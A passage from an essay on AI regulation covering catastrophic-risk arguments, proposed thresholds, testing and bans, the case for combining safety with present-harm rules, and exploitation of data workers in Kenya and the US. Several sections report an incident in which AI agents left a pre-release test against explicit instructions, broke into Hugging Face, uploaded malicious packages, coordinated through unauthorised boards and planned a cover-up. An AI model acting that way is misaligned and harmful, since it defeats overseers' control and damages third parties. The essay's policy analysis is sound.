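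But the same reasoning could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could demand your wallet by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. Price grants that this is a reasonable worry in general, but answers that it does not apply to AI because the probabilities experts claim are "very far from tiny". For example, Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Price admits that there are major figures on both sides, so his answer depends on how much one trusts the worried experts.

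Precaution can also count against slowing down. Amodei writes that his father died a few years before doctors found a cure for his disease. If a pause in AI development delayed such a cure, patients would die because of it, and their deaths would be irreversible too. Someone who fears extinction can answer that a delayed cure would still help later patients, while extinction would leave no one to help. That answer is convincing when the risk of extinction is large, but less so when the risk is a small chance of a disaster that humanity would survive.

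Precaution therefore makes a strong case for cheap measures even if the probability of catastrophe is low, but for expensive ones only if that probability is fairly high. Bengio and his co-authors tried to account for this by proposing automatic triggers, under which companies would bear the heaviest costs only if AI advanced quickly.

### The proposed rules, from thresholds to a ban

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a legal duty begins, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It only determines which companies the other rules apply to. Because abilities are hard to measure, legislators can start with size instead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. It would cover developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps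 of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A size threshold will cover some harmless models, and as methods improve, it might miss a dangerous model built by a small company. Anthropic proposes to review the figures every year and eventually switch to capability tests.

The next measure is a safety plan, in which a developer writes down which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Under Anthropic's framework, companies above the threshold would publish their plans, issue a risk report at least every six months, and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. These duties would cost companies little, since they mostly take up staff time. They would help against carelessness, because outsiders could see when a company had no answer to an obvious danger, but they would help less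 against bad faith. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and he claims that Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows.

Pre-release testing relies less on a company's word. Outside testers would try to get a model to do dangerous things, and Anthropic's framework names four areas for them to test: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would stop a company from selling a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen, if the testers found the problem. Testing takes time, and companies have to show outsiders some of their trade secrets.

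Testing before release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a pre-release test. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei later proposed that companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and that they give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

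Under a licensing system, a company has to wait for permission, whereas if an agency can only block models, the company can go ahead unless the agency objects. The bill from Sanders and Casar would require permission twice, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Licensing would stop a company that could not show its model was safe, even if nobody could show it was dangerous, which would put Price's burden of proof into law. But harmless systems would also have to wait for approval, and large firms could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. The agency would also have to hire experts who could probably earn far more at the companies.

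A pause would stop all training above some level for a time, whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Amodei thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned so little from the models available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, two things had changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet.

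Even so, Amodei asked companies to slow down and not to stop, and called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter to which he links. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let in permanent outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
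3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November Amodei added five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the first of those reasons. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, which gave Amodei, its chief executive, another reason to prefer slow progress to none.

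The permanent ban on superintelligence in the bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 goes furthest. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe and strong public support for it. The bill has no such condition. Under its terms, as Sanders and Casar set them out in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek treaties to extend the ban to the rest of the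 world.

Of all these measures, a ban offers the most protection against a system that escapes before release, because it applies to building the system. Much depends on how the bill defines the banned systems. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which a prosecutor could perhaps apply to models already on sale. The press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, sets a narrower test, under which a system must exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. A model that can bluff at poker has that ability, so the agency would have to define the banned kinds of deception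 carefully before anyone was imprisoned.

The ban's larger drawbacks are lost benefits and the risk that other countries carry on. Castro expects it to sacrifice medical advances and hand China a strategic advantage without removing the danger. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. On China, Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The precedent is encouraging, but inspectors would find training runs harder to count than missiles, because a training run in a data centre looks much like any other heavy computing. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head wants an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents, praised the two legislators but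 declined to endorse the ban.

### Who holds the view now

In 2023, the most prominent supporters of this view were mostly researchers and technology executives. By 2026, they included politicians known for campaigning on wages and inequality. Senator Bernie Sanders is the ranking member of the Senate committee that deals with labour, and Representative Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote Casar's call for "AI populists" who "stand with working people". In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented as a pause to ensure "the safety of humanity".

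Their reasons have little to do with longtermism. Sanders objects to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which is similar to what Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote about unelected tech leaders in 2023. But although these legislators are close to labour, the summary of the superintelligence bill contains nothing about pay or working conditions, for data workers or anyone else. Sanders put his economic demands in a separate bill in June, which would create a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

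The left remains divided. Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, describes the charge of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. The British author Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips answers that wolves are real even though the boy in the fable cried wolf too often. He also points to people who have no AI products to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of systemic risk to banks. Bailey's warning is about catastrophe rather than extinction, and that distinction may explain much of the new support for putting catastrophic risk first. Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher, asked how AI could kill literally everyone. His magazine, *Current Affairs*, later published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, which argues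 that AI clearly risks catastrophic harms "whether or not it will bring about our extinction".

Support has also come from inside AI companies and from the political right. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban, and one of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the current path will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". A week before unveiling the bill, Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser with whom he agrees on little else.

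## The case for regulating both together, and where the aims conflict

People can want the same rule for different reasons, which is why Sanders and Bannon could share a platform, and the combined approach relies on this. Its supporters think the two camps would achieve more together than by arguing over whether present harms or catastrophic risk should come first. Some also say the two problems have the same causes, which, if true, would make the case much stronger.

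### The false-choice argument

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that regulators should address both kinds of risk. Much of their case concerns how laws get made. Rules on present harms would give legislators a statute to amend when new dangers appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe would attract money and politicians who might not otherwise care about discrimination or privacy. The professors see little reason to think that work on one kind of risk will impede work on the other, and survey researchers have since tested this claim.

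Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers who look for toxic answers also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Red teaming can reveal both problems because both show up in single answers. It works less well for another of their examples, Amazon's hiring algorithm, which learned from records of mostly male hires and rated women lower. Any one of its rankings might look reasonable, so the bias would appear only when someone compared many.

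*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) made the stronger claim that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes. Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and that competition rewards companies for releasing systems anyway. The health system that discriminated against Black patients shows the first problem. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them as less needy. Brauner and Chan think that a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could marginalise humanity or even cause its extinction.

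The two failures resemble each other, but the same fix may not work for both. The health system's designers could replace spending with a better measure of illness once somebody noticed the problem. Phillips reports that OpenAI's agents went online although people had explicitly told them not to, and a better measure of need would not have stopped them. Competition is a more convincing link between the two. A company in a hurry may skip both a bias test and a security check on a test environment, so a rule requiring both before it proceeds would help with both problems.

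Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They admitted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on preventing extinction. Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of the philanthropic Omidyar Network, goes further, saying nobody can guard against the longer-term risks without confronting AI in the present. He may be right about institutions, since an agency that has never enforced a rule on hiring software will probably struggle to stop a frontier model.

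### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested in *Bridging the Gap* that people with different causes could cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. The parties to such an agreement agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon, and Stix and Maas credit it with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

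For example, two legislators could vote for the same bill against AI-written propaganda, one because propaganda misleads voters today and the other because a misinformed society would respond badly to a more dangerous AI system later. Stix and Maas also saw room for agreement on military AI, on how researchers publish work that others could misuse, and on systems that steer people's behaviour without their knowledge, but they did not include data workers' pay.

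They supported the idea with three historical cases. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have reduced that field's political influence. By contrast, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, and experts who united against missile defence helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Three chosen cases are weak evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened if the biologists had quarrelled or the nanotechnology researchers had not.

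Stix and Maas acknowledged that this kind of agreement has weaknesses. It can break down suddenly because its members never worked out its limits. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague phrase such as "responsible AI development". "Transparency" could easily become such a phrase. An illustrator who asks for it may want to know whether her pictures were in the training data, while a biosecurity researcher may want the results of tests on pathogens. A transparency law could require either disclosure without the other.

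### Two versions that take sides

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but want a "rights-first" approach. They accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when longtermists treat extinction as categorically more important than any present harm.

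Like other objections to longtermism, this one does not apply to politicians such as Casar. Putting rights first also creates a ranking. Müller and Spielkamp favour moral views in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. On such views, a safety measure that required close surveillance of AI users might be unacceptable even if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Their position is therefore closer to a harm-first view that still considers the future than to a neutral combination.

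Phillips's version starts from the labour movement. The question in the caption under his *Jacobin* essay's opening photograph is how "labor power and state regulation" can form a pincer movement against AI's real dangers without dismissing them as hype. He is arguing partly against another Jacobin essay published a day earlier, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which treats extinction as a fantasy that distracts from real damage. The previous week, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely had argued that extreme labour-market disruption and security dangers are both existential risks, and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

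If concentrated power causes both problems, the two camps share an opponent as well as a list of measures. Union members could also refuse to run a dangerous test, which inspectors cannot do because they don't work inside the companies. But workers do not all want the same thing. The same caption includes a warning against calling blue-collar workers "class traitors", presumably those who build data centres.

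### Could present harms add up to an existential one?

Most of these writers assume that present harms and existential risk are separate problems that happen to need some of the same rules. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions that separation. In the familiar scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster from which humanity never recovers. In her "accumulative" scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

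She illustrates this with an invented future that does not require a superintelligence. By 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have destroyed trust, and people who fear surveillance keep their opinions to themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

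If Kasirzadeh is right, a law on deepfakes or hiring software also helps slightly to prevent an existential catastrophe. She worries about a "risk fragmentation problem", in which some experts study bias, others study extreme risks, and nobody watches how the damage combines. This is a good argument for bringing the two kinds of regulator together.

Her replies to objections are weaker. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is so connected that failures spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. But Covid-19 shows only how fast a shock can travel, and the damage might still not be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that governments should monitor for warning signs, but she leaves the danger levels to later research. Without those levels, a legislator cannot tell how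 much any single law would reduce the risk, and supporters of almost any social policy could claim that it helps prevent collapse.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the camps can settle all their differences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and worry more about entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions and concentrated power. Their list resembles Kasirzadeh's, but they think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they put more blame on "the current path of capitalism" than on attackers.

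Their policy is resilience, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, shows the difference. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so a model trained to refuse will turn away honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer suppliers, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model.

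Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first three contain "no regret" measures that should help whatever AI turns out to be, including transparency for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes releasing models openly, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The no-regret measures require no compromise, but a policy on open release that reduces one danger may increase the other, which is why they say compromise is "unlikely to work".

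*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It admits that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. It also reports no concrete federal action so far even on transparency and auditing, where the camps agree. This is a problem for the combined approach, whose supporters often blame the lack of laws on infighting.

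The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important work. OpenAI's agents did fail during a test, but they broke into another company's systems while doing so. Still, stronger defences at Hugging Face might have kept them out, and such defences are part of resilience.

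### Two cases and five measures

Two cases show how much shared measures would help. The first is hypothetical but resembles Amazon's hiring algorithm. A recruitment agency uses a tool that ranks women below equally qualified men because the developer trained it on ten years of hiring decisions that favoured men. The agency follows the rankings and unlawfully rejects the women.

In the second case, a frontier model leaves the test environment during a developer's internal testing and attacks another company's computers. This case is modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Nation, about 1,200 agents used message boards they had built without permission to coordinate that attack and plan a cover-up. OpenAI disclosed the incident in late July, but the public did not learn its scale until late August.

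The table compares what five popular measures would do in each case and shows what legislators would have to write for one rule to cover both.

| Measure | Biased hiring tool | Frontier model that attacks during a test | What one rule would have to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data disclosure | Useful: reveals the biased hiring records | Little use: the data would seldom predict an escape | Hiring records, and any training in hacking |
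| Published safety plan | Little use if the plan covers only catastrophes | Useful if the plan covers internal tests | Discrimination and internal testing |
| Independent audit | Very useful, with access to the agency's records | Very useful, if auditors come before the test | Two kinds of expertise and two kinds of access |
| Incident reporting | Useful only if a pattern of rejections counts as an incident | Very useful: warns the victim and other targets | Slow patterns as well as sudden events |
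| Whistleblower protection | Useful: staff may see bias that applicants cannot | Very useful: outsiders rarely see internal tests | Staff of developers and deployers of every size |

Training-data disclosure helps most when the data explain the harm. A summary that mentioned only "past applications" would hide the problem, so the developer would have to say how many men and women had applied and how many of each were hired. If the agency used a general chatbot instead, a list of the websites in its training data would reveal very little about how it ranks people. For the frontier model, the useful fact might be that the developer had trained it on hacking exercises, but that would show only what the model could do, not that the test environment was insecure.

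A safety plan has roughly the opposite strengths. Even an excellent plan could do nothing for the rejected women if it covered only the four dangers in Anthropic's proposed framework. A plan would help in the second case if it described how the developer keeps test systems off the internet and who can stop a test, because outside experts could then criticise these arrangements before they failed.

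An audit could help a great deal in both cases, but the auditors would do quite different work. If the agency interviews 20 per cent of male applicants and 10 per cent of female ones, the gap does not prove discrimination, because the men might have had more experience. An auditor could check by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the tool ranked the man higher in 90 pairs out of 100, experience could not explain the difference. These checks would not help a security engineer find holes in a test environment, which she would need to do before the test began.

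The incident-reporting rule would be the hardest to write. A break-in happens at a particular time, and a prompt report lets the victim change its passwords. A rejection caused by an unfair ranking looks like any other, so the law would have to define the incident as something else, such as a failed bias test. Even with break-ins, companies and outsiders may disagree about what counts as an incident. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository of software code, and tried to steal credentials. The Nation reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents had visited RubyGems but called their actions "benign". A company allowed to decide which incidents are harmful will probably report fewer of them.

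Whistleblower protection needs the least rewriting to serve both aims. One provision could protect anyone who reports a breach of the law or a serious danger at any company that makes or uses AI, whether they are a recruiter or a security engineer. A law that protected only reports of catastrophic risk would leave the recruiter out.

The five measures therefore support a modest version of the false-choice argument. All of them could do some good in both cases, but four would need extra provisions to do much in the case where they help less. None would raise data workers' pay. Nor would any of them compensate the women or the company whose computers the model attacked, which is a matter for liability law.

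### Where the aims conflict

The conflict over which companies to cover is partly a drafting problem. A size threshold like Anthropic's would cover OpenAI but miss a small firm that sells hiring software and the agency that buys it. Without a threshold, the small firm might have to publish a plan for preventing biological weapons. Legislators can avoid both results by giving different companies different duties. But the "one body of rules" would then be, in effect, two laws in one document, and opponents could remove either one.

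Choosing whether to regulate uses or models is similarly difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules on uses, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every setting in which people will use it. They even doubt that hiring is a sensible "high-risk" category, since it would include software that reads scanned documents as well as software that rejects applicants. Rules on uses suit the recruitment agency but not an internal test, which has no customer or deployer. Rules on models would cover the test but might miss the agency, because the harm depends partly on what the agency does with the rankings. A combined law needs both kinds of rule, and it must stop the agency from using a developer's certificate as an excuse.

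Open release creates a more basic conflict, which better drafting cannot resolve. When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. Researchers could then test a hiring model without asking the company, and smaller firms could compete with it. But nobody can recall the copies if a model proves able to break into other companies' computers, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on present harms might deter open-source development, and they count this as a benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor count open release among their defences against concentrated power.

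Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions would achieve little, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. But a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to fix weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release might give defenders time. A delay that applied only to the most capable models would affect almost no hiring tools. The conflict would then be limited to a handful of models, though these are the ones both sides care about most.

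Even a well-written law needs staff to enforce it. Phillips mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks, which suggests that an agency with two aims may neglect one. Staff cannot easily switch between the two, since an expert in employment discrimination would struggle to inspect a test environment. Several regulators could divide the work, an arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor favour for other reasons. Employment authorities could examine hiring tools while a specialist agency inspected frontier developers. Neither could then divert the other's staff, although both would still compete for funding.

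The combined approach is most fragile when legislators start to bargain. Mowshowitz could accept losing state rules on deepfakes but not those on the most capable models, while someone who put present harms first might give up the rules on those models to save a state law on hiring. Either trade would leave the other side with less than before. Stix and Maas warned that agreements without shared reasons are brittle, and a coalition that agreed only on a list of measures has no agreed way to decide which to give up first. Its members could promise to reject any deal that dropped half the list, but they might then get nothing, and someone who expects extinction within the decade would find that promise very hard to keep.

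## Exploitative labour in the making and use of AI

Preventing exploitative labour practices was one of the main demands in the 2023 reply, and better audits and safety plans would not change a data worker's pay. DAIR listed "worker exploitation and massive data theft" as a single item, and critics of the industry often combine three complaints. Data workers object to low pay, insecure contracts and psychological injury. Couriers and drivers, among others, object to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. Artists and writers object that companies trained models on their work without asking or paying them.

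The artists' complaint needs a different remedy from the other two. The illustrator in the earlier example never worked for the developer, so higher wages and shorter shifts at a contractor in Nairobi would not help her. She wants the right to refuse the use of her pictures or to charge a fee for it, which is a matter for copyright law. Training-data disclosure would help, because she can hardly claim payment if she cannot show that the company used her pictures. But disclosure would not settle whether the company needed her permission.

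### One task, from San Francisco to Nairobi

Data work usually passes through at least one contractor. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs one contracting chain from interviews with four workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. The contracts ended in 2022, but few later investigations have reported how much each party in a chain was paid.

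In late 2021 OpenAI wanted a filter to detect violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. It signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail, and about three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled them. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT to keep such text from users.

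Three of the workers said that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or roughly one every two to four minutes. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70 passages a shift. The two sides also disagreed about pay.

| Hourly figure for the OpenAI project | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 |
| Junior labeller's take-home pay, according to Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 |
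| Senior checker's take-home pay, according to Perrigo | Up to $2.00 |
| Workers' take-home pay, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | $1.52 |

Whether these wages were low depends on the comparison. Junior labellers took home slightly less than a receptionist's minimum wage, but their figure is after tax and governments normally state minimum wages before tax, so the gap was probably smaller. Critics compare the wages with the $12.50 that OpenAI paid Sama, which was six to nine times as much. Sama replied that this rate also covered buildings, benefits and team leaders. Both comparisons are fair, and by local standards the job seems to have paid about as much as a receptionist's, which is low pay for reading about child abuse all week.

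Sama has also defended its pay by saying that it offered four times the local minimum wage, a claim repeated in the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Four times the receptionist's minimum would be about $6 an hour, far above the highest figure Sama gave for the OpenAI project. Kenya has more than one minimum wage, so Sama may have been using a lower one, or referring to different staff.

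All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. They said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. So although OpenAI chose the texts and agreed the price, Sama set the wage and the working day, and had to cover its costs from a fixed hourly rate.

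### What later surveys and testimony add

The labour rights organisation Equidem has since interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) describes post-traumatic stress, drug dependence and punishment for speaking out. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites Equidem's research, in which 76 workers reported 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression.

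That is alarming, but it does not mean that 60 in every 76 workers are ill. One person may have reported several incidents, and people who agree to an interview may be worse off than those who decline. The count also lacks a comparison group, such as call-centre staff in the same cities. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 of the 113 worked for Meta's contractors, so many of them probably screened social media posts rather than training data. There is strong evidence that this work can injure people, but how often it does so is still unknown.

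American data workers earn more, but many of their complaints are similar. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for this time. Eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut the median worker's real wage to about $11.75 an hour.

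The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were more likely to answer. The write-up is also careless in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23 per cent in one passage and 19 per cent in another. Its percentages are best read as describing only these 160 people. They still show that low pay for data work is not confined to poor countries.

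Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and pays at least the local minimum wage. Most of the American respondents said they could opt out of sensitive material or change projects. But a right to refuse helps workers little if refusing means going without pay. Eleven per cent of the respondents said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign a consent form, and a worker at the contractor Telus feared that there would be no other tasks.

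Confidentiality clauses make this labour harder to study. Equidem found that they silence workers, and an American worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they also hurt her colleagues' CVs, because workers may not describe their work in detail. Researchers hear mostly from people willing to take a risk, usually under a false name. A transparency law could help by making such clauses unenforceable when a worker describes her pay, hours or an injury.

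### Unions and the Kenyan court cases

Kenyan courts are considering whether workers can hold a technology company responsible for what its contractor did. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued over poor conditions and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued the following year, after Sama dismissed them too. They allege that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, blacklisted them. Meta argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya, because it did not operate there or employ the moderators. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, but overturned an order to keep paying the moderators until the dispute ended.

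No court has yet decided whether the moderators' allegations are true. A court order reported in April 2026 only required a Meta director to face cross-examination, although the headline in allAfrica's *Kenya* said the court had backed the moderators. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the case was back before the labour court on 19 October. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion over claims that include human trafficking, modern slavery and intentional harm to mental health. A further 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

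The petitioners screened Facebook posts, so their injuries are only indirect evidence about AI training. But AI companies also hire through contractors in Nairobi, and a judgment against Meta would worry any company that does. The case has already taken four years to reach cross-examination, and one petitioner said that most of the group were getting worse while they waited.

More than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI also formed a union in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. A strike threatens an employer only if the client cannot easily switch contractors, and Meta had already switched once. The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, wants governments to regulate the outsourcing industry. Ngugi (2026)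 reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the group has also called for compensation and for investigations of the companies.

### How software sets pay and dismisses people

Data workers are often subject to algorithmic management. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), workers in Nairobi describe software that tracks their tasks per hour, errors, decision speed and idle time. Managers use the scores to decide shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Some workers are put "on the bench", unpaid but required to stay available. A moderator from Tigray lost bonuses while judging ambiguous posts about the war in his home region, because the software treated every decision as equally easy. AlgorithmWatch found its witnesses partly through Telegram and WhatsApp groups and gives no sample size, so their testimony does not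 show how common these practices are.

Pay-setting software can be as simple as a timer. If a task pays $15 an hour and the system allows five minutes for it, a rater who needs ten minutes gets $1.25, so her real rate is $7.50 an hour. A Telus worker described this arrangement to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and said that the video he had to check in five minutes could be three hours long. On another platform, Outlier, a former worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. This kind of testing is called red teaming, and people on both sides of this debate want more of it. Poor working conditions can make safety tests less reliable, because a tester who is paid only when the model fails has a reason to exaggerate failures, and a rater with five minutes to check a three-hour video has to guess.

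A delivery app offers a courier an order at a price that may depend on distance, demand and bonus schemes. It records whether she accepts, how long she takes and how customers rate her, and the company can use those records to decide which orders to show her next. If her scores fall too low, the software may lock her account, which in effect dismisses her. One Outlier worker was locked out for three months and received only a template email as an explanation. After a manager restored the account, the worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the lockout.

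Couriers can earn less per hour than the price shown for each order suggests. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that workers in several countries said they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. If each order pays €5 and takes 20 minutes, the rate looks like €15 an hour, but a courier who spends 40 per cent of her hours waiting earns €9 an hour, before paying for her bicycle and phone.

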